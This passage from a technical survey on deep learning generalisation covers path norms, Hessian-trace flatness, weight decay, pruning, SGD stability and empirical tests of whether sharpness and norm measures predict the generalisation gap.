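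The l1 path norm gives a much better guarantee for this task. Four hidden units compute the label exactly:

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\big(\phi(x_1+x_2)+\phi(-x_1-x_2)-\phi(x_1-x_2)-\phi(x_2-x_1)\big)$$

The l1 path norm of this network is 4 for any D, so the earlier bound is of order √(log D/m). Limiting the l1 path norm favours functions of a few inputs, but limiting the Euclidean length does not, so the number of examples needed can differ greatly between the two norms.

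### Weight decay favours the same functions

Weight decay leads to the same norm without using curvature. Unit j contributes $\|u_j\|_2^2+v_j^2$ to the sum of squared weights, and rescaling can lower this to a minimum of $2|v_j|\|u_j\|_2$. The smallest sum of squares over all rescalings is therefore twice the grouped path norm.

Neyshabur and colleagues proved this in the paper that introduced the path norm. They rescale every hidden unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, which turns the grouped path norm into the sum of the absolute output weights. Weight decay on both layers therefore acts like an l1 penalty on the output weights. Such a penalty tends to favour few distinct hidden units.

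For uncorrelated inputs, weight decay and the smallest trace rank functions in the same order, but different weights minimise them. Weight decay is smallest when the norm of a unit's incoming weight vector equals the magnitude of its outgoing weight, while the trace is smallest when the norm is √D times that magnitude. With D = 784 inputs, the weights that minimise weight decay have a trace 14 times the smallest possible.

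Wen and colleagues saw the connection in an experiment with D = 30 and 100 training examples. Gradient descent with weight decay reached perfect test accuracy, as did SAM with batches of one example. The Hessian trace fell during training with weight decay, although weight decay does not penalise it directly.

### What changes with real data

Real inputs change the weights $A_j$ and $B_j$, sometimes so much that the smallest trace gives little information about the path norm. Let $S_j$ be the sum of $xx^\top$ over the examples that activate unit j, divided by m. Then

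$$A_j=u_j^\top S_ju_j,\qquad B_j=\mathrm{Tr}(S_j)$$

so large weights add little to the trace if they point in directions in which the data hardly vary.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Suppose two of them are always equal in the training data. A hidden unit with incoming weights (10, −9) on these pixels gives the same training outputs as one with weights (1, 0), and contributes the same amount to the smallest trace. With an outgoing weight of 1, the first unit adds 19 to the l1 path norm and the second adds 1. Their outputs differ on new images where the two pixels are unequal, but the trace on the training data does not reflect this difference.

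The path norm and the smallest trace also depend on the units of the inputs. If pixels are recorded from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, a network without biases computes the same function of the image when its incoming weights are divided by 255, which also divides the path norm by 255. The smallest trace becomes 255 times as large, because $A_j$ stays the same while $B_j$ grows by a factor of 255². Bounds that multiply the path norm by the size of the inputs do not change.

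Biases can break the link altogether, because they allow a unit to respond to a single example. The earlier memorising network did this for inputs of ten numbers, each +1 or −1, with a hidden unit φ(s·x − 9) for each example s that is active only there. One hidden layer is enough if the label is the unit's outgoing weight. Counting the bias as a weight from a constant input of 1, $A_j=1/m$ and $B_j=11/m$, so

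$$T_{\min}=2m\cdot\frac{\sqrt{11}}{m}\approx6.6$$

for any number of examples. The l1 path norm is still 19 per example, or 19,456 for all 1,024 inputs. Without biases, a unit cannot avoid half of a symmetric data set in this way.

### How far the output moves when the weights change

A second link holds at any depth. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, compare the outputs of one network with two weight settings, w and w′. If no weight has opposite signs in the two settings, then for every input x

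$$\|f_w(x)-f_{w'}(x)\|_1\ \le\ \max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\,\|\Phi(w)-\Phi(w')\|_1$$

where Φ is the path-lifting and $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute input. The 1 in the maximum covers paths that start at a bias. The theorem applies to the same architectures as their path norm. The earlier Lipschitz inequality fixed the weights and changed the input, whereas this one fixes the input and changes the weights, so it bears directly on flatness.

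The proof uses a curve from w to w′ on which the logarithm of each weight's size changes at a constant rate. As in the earlier argument for changes to the input, the set of active units changes only finitely many times. Between these switches, the output changes by at most the input size times the change in the path products. Each path product only rises or only falls along the curve, so the changes in the path products add up to exactly the distance between their values at w and w′.

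The sign condition is necessary. The one-unit network has the same path product at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1, so without the condition the inequality would imply that the network computes the same function at both settings, but the functions differ. On any continuous route between the two settings, u must pass through zero, so the path product falls to 0 and rises again.

Small enough changes to non-zero weights always meet the condition, but the smallest weight sets the limit. Random noise of equal size on every weight will usually flip some signs in a large network. Noise in proportion to the weights avoids this. If every weight changes by at most a share ε of its own size, with ε below 1, then each path product in a network of d layers changes by at most a share $(1+\varepsilon)^d-1$. The theorem therefore implies

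$$\|f_w(x)-f_{w'}(x)\|_1\ \le\ \max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\,\big((1+\varepsilon)^d-1\big)\,\phi_1(w)$$

where $\phi_1$ is the l1 path norm. For ten layers and changes of 1 per cent, the output moves by at most about 10.5 per cent of the path norm, for inputs no larger than 1. At an interpolating minimum with one output, half the squared error rises by at most half the square of this movement. For the one-unit network with ε = 0.1, that gives 0.022, while the adaptive sharpness at the same radius was 0.0107.

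A small path norm guarantees flatness under proportional perturbations, but a large one does not imply sharpness. For the memorising network with a path norm of 19,456, the bound allows perturbations of 1 per cent to change the output by up to 391. On the training examples they change it by at most 0.38, because only one unit is active at a time. The bound is also unlikely to be very informative for trained ResNets, because their l1 path norms are very large.

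The same inequality can be used to bound the generalisation gap by counting how many clearly different networks fit within a given path norm. Gonon and colleagues report that this bound is looser than the one they had already obtained by peeling.

### Pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some weights to zero. This never reverses a weight's sign, so the theorem applies. Pruning can only shrink path products, so the distance between the path-liftings of the original and pruned networks equals the drop in the path norm, which takes two forward passes to compute.

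For a single weight, the drop is the sum of the absolute path products that pass through it. In the example network 2 max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) − max(0, 3x₁), the drop is 2 for the weight of 1, 4 for the weight of −2, 3 for both the weight of 3 and the outgoing weight of −1, and 6 for the outgoing weight of 2. Gonon and colleagues remove the weights with the smallest drops. This changes the output by at most the sum of these drops times the input size. For example, removing the weight of 1 changes the output by at most 2 for inputs no larger than 1.

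Magnitude pruning, the usual method, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, so its choice depends on how the weights are scaled. If we double the second unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight, the function does not change, but the outgoing weight becomes −0.5. Magnitude pruning would now remove that weight first and lose the whole unit, whereas the path-based choice stays the same.

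Gonon and colleagues tested path-based pruning and magnitude pruning on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. After pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trained again. The two methods reached the same test accuracy when they removed the same share of weights, from 10 to 80 per cent. When the researchers randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, magnitude pruning chose different weights and lost a lot of accuracy. The path-based method therefore protects against rescaling but does not otherwise improve accuracy. Scoring all 12 million weights took 32 milliseconds with the path-based method and 3.2 milliseconds with magnitude pruning.

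### Deeper networks

The trace is still the average squared gradient at an interpolating minimum of a deeper network, but minimising it over rescalings is harder because neighbouring layers share factors. A chain with one unit per layer is the easiest case. With a single training example x = 1, positive weights and a product of weights r, the path norm is r and the smallest trace is

$$d\,r^{2(d-1)/d}$$

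The trace is 2r for two layers and 10r¹·⁸ for ten. Even when r = 1, it grows with depth while the path norm stays at 1. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives a similar example in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows linearly with depth.

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, found the corresponding formula for deep linear networks, which have no ReLU functions. Such a network multiplies its weight matrices into a single matrix $M=W_d\cdots W_1$, with D inputs and k outputs. Each training example is a matrix X, and the prediction is the sum of the entries of M, each multiplied by the matching entry of X. The examples must satisfy a restricted isometry property: for every matrix of rank 1, the average squared prediction is within a share δ of the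 sum of its squared entries. The smallest trace among all weights that produce M is then within a share δ of

$$d\,(Dk)^{1/d}\,\|M\|_*^{2(d-1)/d}$$

where the nuclear norm $\|M\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of M. The proof first bounds the sum over layers by the geometric mean of its terms. It then uses the fact that the nuclear norm of a product is at most the product of the Frobenius norms of its two factors.

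At every depth, the flattest interpolating solution therefore comes close to having the smallest nuclear norm, which favours matrices of low rank. With random Gaussian examples, this solution's error on new data is at most of order $(D+k)\|M^*\|_*^2/m$, up to logarithms, where $M^*$ is the true matrix. Gatmiry and colleagues recovered a 60 × 60 matrix of rank 3 from 600 examples, using networks of up to ten layers. At each training step they added noise to the labels, which is known to push training towards a small trace. The trace and the nuclear norm fell together, and the test loss dropped sharply. Training without this noise gave a much larger test loss.

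However, the nuclear norm is not a path norm. In a network without ReLU functions, we can rotate a hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next layer. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) notes that such rotations preserve all the Hessian's eigenvalues, but they can change the path norm. A 64 × 64 matrix with entries ±1/8 and orthogonal rows has a nuclear norm of 64, the same as the identity matrix. Its absolute entries sum to 512, and any network that produces it has an l1 path norm of at least 512.

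The result also depends on the data. If the identity matrix is the only example and M is symmetric with positive eigenvalues $\sigma_i$, the smallest trace is $d\sum_i\sigma_i^{2(d-1)/d}$. For large d, the sum approaches the sum of squared eigenvalues, which does not favour low rank. Gatmiry and colleagues know of no closed formula for the smallest trace with more than two layers and general data.

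No comparable identity is known yet for deep ReLU networks. The formula of Ibayashi and colleagues for layer-wise rescaling holds at any depth, but it contains the traces of the layers instead of path products. A small example shows that the path norm alone cannot determine the smallest trace over rescalings. The network has three layers, with one input, two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The first-layer units have incoming weights of 1 and feed the second-layer unit through weights 10 and −9, and the output weight is 1. At x = 1, the output is 1, the path norm is 19, and the smallest trace is 3 × 19^(2/3), or about 21. A three-layer chain with the same path norm has a smallest trace of 3 × 19^(4/3), or about 152. With one hidden layer, the cancellation between 10 and −9 makes no difference, and the corresponding two networks both have a smallest trace of 38.

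## Do flat minima always generalise?

Flat minima do not always generalise. For networks with one hidden layer, some theorems guarantee a low test error at flat minima, but others describe networks that are as flat as any interpolating network can be and still fail on every new input. The outcome depends largely on whether a hidden unit can respond to only one training example.

### From stable training to smooth functions

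*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) connects SGD training to test error in three steps. SGD can settle only at flat minima, the network's function at a flat minimum changes slowly with its input, and such a function is accurate close to the training examples.

For the first step, let $a_i$ be the gradient of the output at training input $x_i$ with respect to the weights. Near an interpolating minimum, one SGD step with learning rate η and batch size B multiplies the displacement from the minimum by approximately

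$$I-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}}a_ia_i^\top$$

If displacements grow on average, SGD moves away. Ma and Ying call a minimum stable to order k if the k-th moments of the displacement stay bounded. They prove that at such a minimum, for every weight j,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_{ij}^{2k}\ \le\ \frac{2^kB^{k-1}}{\eta^k}$$

For k = 1, the left-hand side is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to weight j, so no such derivative can exceed 2/η. For k > 1, the inequality also excludes minima where gradients are modest on average but very large for a few examples.

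The second step uses the fact that the input x enters the network only through the product $W_1x$. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to $W_1x$, then the gradient with respect to x is $W_1^\top g$, and the gradient with respect to $W_1$ is $gx^\top$. Comparing their sizes and averaging over the training examples gives

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|_2^2\ \le\ \frac{\|W_1\|_\sigma^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|_2^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

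Rescaling can make this bound very loose. In the one-unit network v max(0, ux), the slope at x = 1 is 1 at both (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the right-hand side is 2 at the first point and about 10,000 at the second. Keeping only the first layer's share of the trace would give 1 at both. Ma and Ying respond that SGD keeps the layers roughly in balance. When they trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, the norm of the first layer rose from 1.03 to 2.27 and then levelled off. Across networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, the gradients with respect to the weights and the inputs were strongly correlated, and both were smaller after training with large learning rates or small batches.

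The third step needs assumptions about the data. Suppose that all but a share ε of new inputs lie within a distance δ of some training example, that the true function has a bounded slope, and that neither it nor the network exceeds M in size. If the minimum is stable to order k and the gradients do not grow too much near the training examples, the mean squared error on new data is at most of order

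$$m^{1/k}\,\delta^2+\varepsilon M^2$$

The hidden constants include the number of weights raised to the power 1/k. For inputs on a surface of dimension q, the distance to the nearest training example is typically of order $m^{-1/q}$, so the first term shrinks if q is below 2k. It may shrink very slowly, since halving the distance on a 20-dimensional surface takes about a million times as many examples.

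Under the same assumptions, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example has an error of order $\delta^2+\varepsilon M^2$. The theorem therefore shows that a stable minimum is not much worse than this rule, but it does not explain why networks often do better.

### The same argument on the quotient space

Miyagawa adapts these three steps to the quotient space described earlier. Let F be the quotient flatness, the Hessian trace on that space. At an interpolating minimum, F is the average squared length of the gradients $a_i$, now taken on the quotient space.

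The stability theorem has a short proof. Suppose that one SGD step does not increase the expected squared length of any displacement. Let A be the average of $a_ia_i^\top$ over the batch, so that the step multiplies a displacement by I − ηA. Adding up the condition over a set of perpendicular directions gives

$$2\eta\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Tr}(A)\ \ge\ \eta^2\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Tr}(A^2)$$

The expected trace of A is F. The trace of A² is at least the sum of $\|a_i\|^4$ over the batch, divided by B², and the expectation of this is at least F²/B. Therefore

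$$F\le\frac{2B}{\eta}$$

For a batch size B of 10 and a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit is 200. It weakens as B grows, and when B equals the number of examples m, it is no better than limiting each of the m possible non-zero eigenvalues to 2/η.

The same algebra works with ordinary gradients, and for B = 1 it gives the previous section's limit of 2/η on the Hessian trace. But the quotient version describes SGD steps on the quotient space, while ordinary training takes steps in weight space. In the one-unit network, the second derivative on the quotient space is 1, so gradient descent there is stable for any learning rate up to 2, compared with about 0.02 for ordinary gradient descent at (10, 0.1). The theorem therefore does not show that ordinary SGD selects minima with low quotient flatness.

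To reach the test error, Miyagawa assumes that the training inputs have non-overlapping neighbourhoods of radius ε that together contain all but a share δ of new inputs. No neighbourhood may contain more than a share ν/m of them, and the network must be exactly linear within each one. If the true function has a slope of at most L and neither function exceeds M, the mean squared error is at most

$$2\nu\varepsilon^2\,(C F+L^2)+4M^2\delta$$

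where C depends on the norm of the first layer, the size of the inputs and the choice of metric. To see why, take a new input close to $x_i$. The network's output differs from the label $y_i$ by at most ε times its slope at $x_i$, and the true value differs from $y_i$ by at most εL. The quotient flatness limits the average squared slope.

Miyagawa tested the bound on small networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. The test inputs came from balls of radius 0.15 around the training inputs, so the covering assumption held by construction. All 28 networks that fitted the training data satisfied the bound. The experiment checks the theorem but gives no evidence that real data meet its conditions. Miyagawa acknowledges that the covering assumption is restrictive for diffuse, high-dimensional data.

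### Why one dimension is easier than many

Other results on stable minima do not require new inputs to lie close to training examples. Wu and Su (2023) prove that stability limits the grouped path norm of two-layer ReLU networks, as described in the previous section. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao et al., 2024) gives a guarantee for networks with a single input.

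The formula for the smallest trace over rescalings shows why having a single input dimension helps. Suppose 100 training inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and every label is 0 except one in the middle, which is 1. To fit that label, the function has to rise and fall again between neighbouring examples, so its slope goes from 0 to 100, to −100 and back to 0, a total change of 400. Each ReLU unit changes the slope at one point and stays active on everything to one side of it. Near the middle, that side contains about half the data, so each slope change of 1 adds nearly 0.3 to the trace. The spike therefore adds more than 100.

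If the odd label belongs to the last example, a single unit active only on that example can fit it, adding just 0.028. SGD with one example per step and a learning rate of 0.1 is stable only where the trace is at most 20. SGD could therefore settle at a minimum that memorises the last example, but not at one with a spike in the middle.

With many input dimensions, almost every example can be like the last one, because a hyperplane can separate it from all the others. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe the consequences in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*. According to Vardhan and colleagues, their bound on the excess test loss is of order $D^{-1/D}$ when there are about as many examples as input dimensions D. For D = 100 this factor is 0.95, so the bound is of little use. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues consider inputs drawn from a finite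 mixture of low-dimensional subspaces in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025).

### A flattest minimum that memorises

Wen and colleagues prove that some of the flattest minima only memorise the training data. Their example is the task from the previous section, where the input x consists of D random signs and the label is $x_1x_2$. The network has one hidden layer, this time with biases.

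They first find how flat an interpolating network can be. Each bias counts as a weight from a constant input of 1, so every input has length √(D+1). If unit j is active on an example, let $h_j$ be its output there and $v_j$ its outgoing weight. The squared gradient at that example is then

$$(D+1)\sum_{\text{active }j}v_j^2+\sum_{\text{active }j}h_j^2\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{D+1}\,\Big|\sum_{\text{active }j}v_jh_j\Big|=2\sqrt{D+1}$$

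The last equality holds because the network's output must be 1 or −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian trace of an interpolating network of any width is therefore at least 2√(D+1).

The memorising network from the previous section reaches this minimum after rescaling. Its hidden unit for training example $x_i$ then has incoming weights $rx_i$, bias −r(D − 1) and outgoing weight $y_i/r$, where $r=(D+1)^{1/4}$. The unit outputs r at $x_i$ and 0 at every other sign vector, so the network outputs $y_i$ at $x_i$. Only one unit is active on each training example, so the squared gradient there is (D+1)/r² + r² = 2√(D+1).

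On every input outside the training set, all the units are off and the output is 0. With D = 30 and 100 training examples, the network is right on only those 100 of about 1.07 billion possible inputs.

An equally flat network solves the task perfectly. It has four hidden units, one for each choice of signs in max(0, ±x₁ ± x₂ − 1), and each outgoing weight is the product of the two signs. Exactly one unit is active on any input, and with the same scaling factor r the trace is again 2√(D+1). For D = 30, both networks have a trace of about 11.1, but the l1 path norm, counting biases, is 12 for this network and 5,900 for the memorising one.

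Weight decay can also distinguish them, because it favours a small grouped path norm. In an experiment with D = 30 and 100 examples, SAM with a batch size of one found a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but generalised much worse. SAM's test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs.

The theorem also covers deeper networks and other data, requiring only that every training input be a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Removing the biases changes the result for the sign task. Every flattest minimum then has a mean squared test error of order D/m, up to logarithmic factors, by the limit on the grouped path norm from the previous section. The neural tangent kernel, a kernel method, needs at least on the order of D² examples for this task.

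They also studied simplified forms of batch and layer normalisation. The batch version divides each hidden unit's output by its root mean square over the training set, and the layer version divides all the hidden outputs for one input by the Euclidean norm of the vector they form. Both normalised networks also have biases.

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest minima generalise? | Did SAM generalise in the experiment? |
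|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a strong condition on the training set | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the last case, some memorising and some generalising minima have the smallest possible trace, yet SAM found one that generalises almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must explain why SAM reached that minimum.

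Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) give another counterexample, for smooth convex losses, in *Flat Minima and Generalization*. As Vardhan and colleagues describe it, the inputs consist of zeros and ones, and the proof needs a coordinate that is zero in every training example. The training loss can be perfectly flat along that coordinate even if the coordinate matters for new data. Vardhan and colleagues object that the loss function is handcrafted and does not correspond to a real regression or classification task.

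### Gaussian inputs

Vardhan and colleagues argue that both counterexamples rely on discrete inputs, and prove two positive results for Gaussian inputs. Their networks have one hidden layer and no biases, there are as many examples as input dimensions, and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input.

The first result, described earlier, is that some interpolating minima with a high test error have a trace about √m times the smallest possible, even after the best rescaling. The extra factor comes from the outgoing weights, which have to fit m essentially unrelated numbers if the hidden units carry no information about the labels. With incoming weights of length 1, the outgoing weights then need a total size of order √m, whereas a network with the right hidden units needs only a constant total. For quadratic activations the factor is $m^{2/3}$.

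This class of bad minima is narrow because it requires that no linear combination of the incoming weight vectors point close to a relevant direction. If a network has D hidden units with linearly independent incoming weights, their linear combinations include every direction, so most wide networks fall outside the class.

The second result is that the flattest interpolating networks generalise if the labels have very little noise and a two-layer network can represent the true function almost exactly. The excess test loss then shrinks as the number of examples $m$ grows, at best like $1/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 examples, 20,000 hidden units and labels of typical size 1, the standard deviation of the noise must be below roughly 0.00007, and the best rate requires about a hundredth of that.

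Vardhan and colleagues also ran experiments with 100 input dimensions and 500 examples. They fixed how closely the incoming weights aligned with the relevant directions, then computed the outgoing weights that minimised the trace. When the labels depended on five directions, flatter solutions had a lower test loss for every activation they tried. With a single relevant direction and ReLU units, flatness was poorly related to test loss because some badly aligned networks were also flat. For a target that two-layer networks approximate badly, the flattest solution had a high test loss.

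Discrete inputs make the memorising network easy to build. In the sign task, $x_i\cdot x$ is D at the memorised example and at most D − 2 at every other input, so one fixed threshold excludes them all. There is no such gap for continuous inputs, because new inputs can be arbitrarily close to $x_i$.

But this does not rule out memorisation. D Gaussian inputs in D dimensions are almost surely linearly independent, which makes every one of them a corner of their convex hull, although Vardhan and colleagues claim this is unlikely. For D = 100, the inner product of an example with itself is about 100, while its inner product with another example typically has magnitude about 10. A unit with a bias could therefore single out one example among billions and stay off on nearly all new inputs. The theorem of Wen and colleagues then applies, so ReLU networks with biases also have flattest minima that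 memorise when the data is Gaussian. Vardhan and colleagues extend their results to networks with biases, but their argument excludes activations that are zero on one side, such as the ReLU.

An experiment by Wen and colleagues also suggests that the biases matter more than the discreteness. They drew inputs uniformly from a ten-dimensional ball and trained with SAM. The network without biases again generalised much better than the one with biases.

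Even without biases, the flattest minima can fail when there are no more examples than input dimensions. Suppose the true function is max(0, x₁), and the training inputs are (1, 1) with label 1 and (−1, 1) with label 0. For any t ≥ 0, the one-unit network

$$f(x)=\max\big(0,\ (1+t)x_1-t\,x_2\big)$$

fits both examples. The value of t does not affect the unit's output on either of them, so it does not affect the Hessian trace. After the best rescaling, the trace is √2, the smallest possible for any interpolating network without biases. At the new input (1, −1), however, the network outputs 1 + 2t instead of 1.

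A flat minimum can also generalise badly with D Gaussian examples when the true function is a single ReLU unit. Because the inputs are linearly independent, we can add a vector to the incoming weights that is perpendicular to every input with a positive label and has a negative dot product with all the others. This leaves the outputs and the trace on the training data unchanged, with the trace within about 25 per cent of the smallest possible, but the error on new data can be as large as we like.

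This does not contradict the second theorem, which covers only one weight setting at a time. The added vector depends on the training data, as trained weights always do. Wen and colleagues' bias-free theorem avoids the problem by covering all the flattest minima together, but it requires a factor of order log D more examples than input dimensions.

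## Do these measures predict which trained networks generalise better?

In some collections of trained networks, those with lower values of these measures usually generalise better, but this ranking can fail or even reverse when researchers vary a different part of the training. The answer also depends on whether we want correlation, prediction or causation. A measure correlates with the generalisation gap if, within one collection of networks, a higher value usually goes with a larger gap. It predicts the gap if this still holds for networks trained in new ways. It is a cause of the gap if changing the measure alone would change the gap.

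Correlation is the easiest kind of evidence to find, and the weakest. Suppose small batches make minima flatter and also, for an unrelated reason, lower the test error. Flatness then correlates with test error across networks trained with different batch sizes, but flattening a minimum by some other means would not lower the test error.

### Spoiled minima and wider networks

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues ran three early tests on networks with zero training error. They divided every norm by the margin because larger scores keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after the network classifies every example correctly. Without this division, the norm would mostly reflect how long the network had trained.

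The first test used a VGG network, a type of convolutional network, trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either real or random labels. The l1 path norm, the l2 path norm and two measures based on layer norms were all higher with random labels, and the difference grew with the number of examples. A good measure should behave this way, because the network has to memorise each randomly labelled example separately. Sharpness alone sometimes ranked the networks in the wrong order, as described earlier. It did better when combined with the size of the weights, because the networks trained on random labels had larger weights at the same expected sharpness.

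The second test compared minima of the same training loss. Neyshabur and colleagues took 10,000 correctly labelled images and added a "confusion set" of randomly labelled ones. The network fitted both sets, so it was always at an interpolating minimum for the correct images, but its test error and the norms rose with the size of the confusion set. Sharpness alone again did poorly, while the combination of sharpness and weight size ordered the minima correctly by test error.

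The third test varied the width of networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST. Test error kept falling beyond the 32 units needed to fit the data. All the norms fell as width increased to 128 units, but then the l1 path norm and the Frobenius-based measure rose. The l2 path norm continued to fall, but the bound that uses it also contains the number of hidden units, and including that factor removed the decrease. The combination of sharpness and weight size also stopped predicting test error at 128 units, so no measure explained why the widest networks did best.

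These experiments show that norms can separate good minima from deliberately spoiled ones. This is easier than ranking the networks people train in practice, which have all learned from real labels.

### A comparison of 2,187 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on that harder task in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three values for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second data set of house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000 networks and gave consistent results.

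Training stopped once the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs instead, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss itself would have predicted the generalisation gap. The experiments also left out data augmentation, because many networks could not reach this loss with it.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation τ. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher value also had the larger generalisation gap. The score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 to 1. The path norm scored 0.373, which means it put about 69 per cent of pairs in the right order.

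This score can mislead when one hyperparameter dominates. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this collection, and Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracks depth but is otherwise random would score 0.362, almost as much as the path norm. They therefore computed a stricter score from groups of three networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, averaging τ over all such groups for each hyperparameter and then over the seven hyperparameters. On this score, the depth-based measure gets 0.11 and the path norm gets 0.311.

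The table gives both scores and each measure's lowest result for any single hyperparameter. "Relative worst-case sharpness" is based on the smallest perturbation, relative to the size of the weights, that raises the training error to 10 per cent. A smaller perturbation means a sharper minimum.

| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average over hyperparameters | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative worst-case sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 (dropout) |
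| PAC-Bayes measure, worst perturbation | 0.400 | 0.398 | −0.359 (dropout) |
| PAC-Bayes measure, random noise | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.086 (width) |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.049 (learning rate) |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.119 (dropout) |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | −0.553 (depth) |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.516 (dropout) |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 (depth) |
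| Spectral complexity | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 (depth) |

Sharpness measures did best overall. Spectral complexity, from the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, put 77 per cent of all pairs of networks in the wrong order. Dropout made many measures less accurate because it shrank the generalisation gap while several norms grew.

The path norm was the best of the norms, but much of its success came from depth, where it scored 0.934. It averaged 0.207 over the other six hyperparameters, and its score of 0.049 for the learning rate was close to chance.

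To get closer to causes, Jiang and colleagues tested how much a measure helps predict the gap when some of the hyperparameters are already known. If the batch size drives both the measure and the gap, the measure should add nothing once we know the batch size. They calculated how much of the uncertainty about the order of the gaps a measure removes, given each choice of up to two hyperparameters, and kept the lowest value. This was 5.4 per cent for relative worst-case sharpness, 3.6 per cent for spectral complexity and 2.4 per cent for the path norm, compared with about 0.01 per cent for a random measure. Spectral complexity does well here because the calculation ignores whether the relation is positive or negative. These values are low, but even the true gap scored only 5.0 per cent after moderate noise was added to it.

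This test cannot show that a measure causes good generalisation, because it conditions on at most two of the seven hyperparameters and changes the hyperparameters rather than the measure itself. Jiang and colleagues see two problems with trying to change the measure directly by adding it to the loss as a penalty. The penalty may make training harder, in which case a bad result would be little evidence against the measure. The optimiser may also already tend towards low values without a penalty, so adding one would change nothing.

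A good result from a penalty is also ambiguous, because a penalty can help even if its measure doesn't predict which networks generalise better. SAM often improves test accuracy, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, described earlier, included flatter minima with a higher test error. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction for weight decay in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026). Weight decay often lowers test error, but the sum of squared weights changes under rescaling, so a low sum need not go with a small generalisation gap across many networks.

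### What an average can hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that this way of scoring can obscure both failures and successes. They argued for judging measures by distributional robustness, meaning a measure should work in every environment, such as every kind of change to the training, and not just on average. The theory that a lower norm gives a smaller gap is wrong if the opposite happens whenever dropout changes, even if it is right for the other six hyperparameters.

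The ranking of measures in Jiang and colleagues' table depends on whether we use their average or lowest scores. By average score, the PAC-Bayes measure with the worst perturbation is second and the path norm is fourth. By lowest score, the path norm rises to third and the PAC-Bayes measure falls to fifth, because it orders about 68 per cent of pairs wrongly when only dropout changes. Relative worst-case sharpness is first in both rankings, but its lowest score of 0.148 corresponds to ordering only 57 per cent of pairs correctly.

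Even these lowest results are averages over 729 groups of three networks, so a score near zero could mean that the measure is uninformative in every group, or that it works well in half of them and gives the reverse order in the other half.

### Invariant sharpness in larger models

The networks that Jiang and colleagues tested were small by current standards, and none were transformers. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. This measure limits perturbations relative to the size of each weight. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. Most of their results concern test error, not the generalisation gap.

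They first used three collections of models that others had trained:

- **Vision transformers trained on ImageNet.** The 56 models had test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent. Depending on whether the scores were first brought to a common scale, the correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative, so in the second case the flattest models tended to have the highest error.
- **CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet.** CLIP learns from images and their captions. Across 72 models, sharpness did not identify those with the lowest ImageNet error. On sketches and other unusual images, the flatter models consistently did worse.
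- **BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.** These 50 language models differed only in the random seed. Their error on one test set designed to expose shortcuts ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

The ImageNet models had not fitted their training data completely, so sharpness may have reflected the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. To rule this out, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1 per cent. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness and several radii. Flatter minima went with lower test error among ResNets with the same data augmentation, but this pattern did not hold reliably across all the networks. The correlation between sharpness and test error across all the ResNets was 0.30 or −0.36,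 depending on whether they normalised the scores, and for the transformers it was as low as −0.68.

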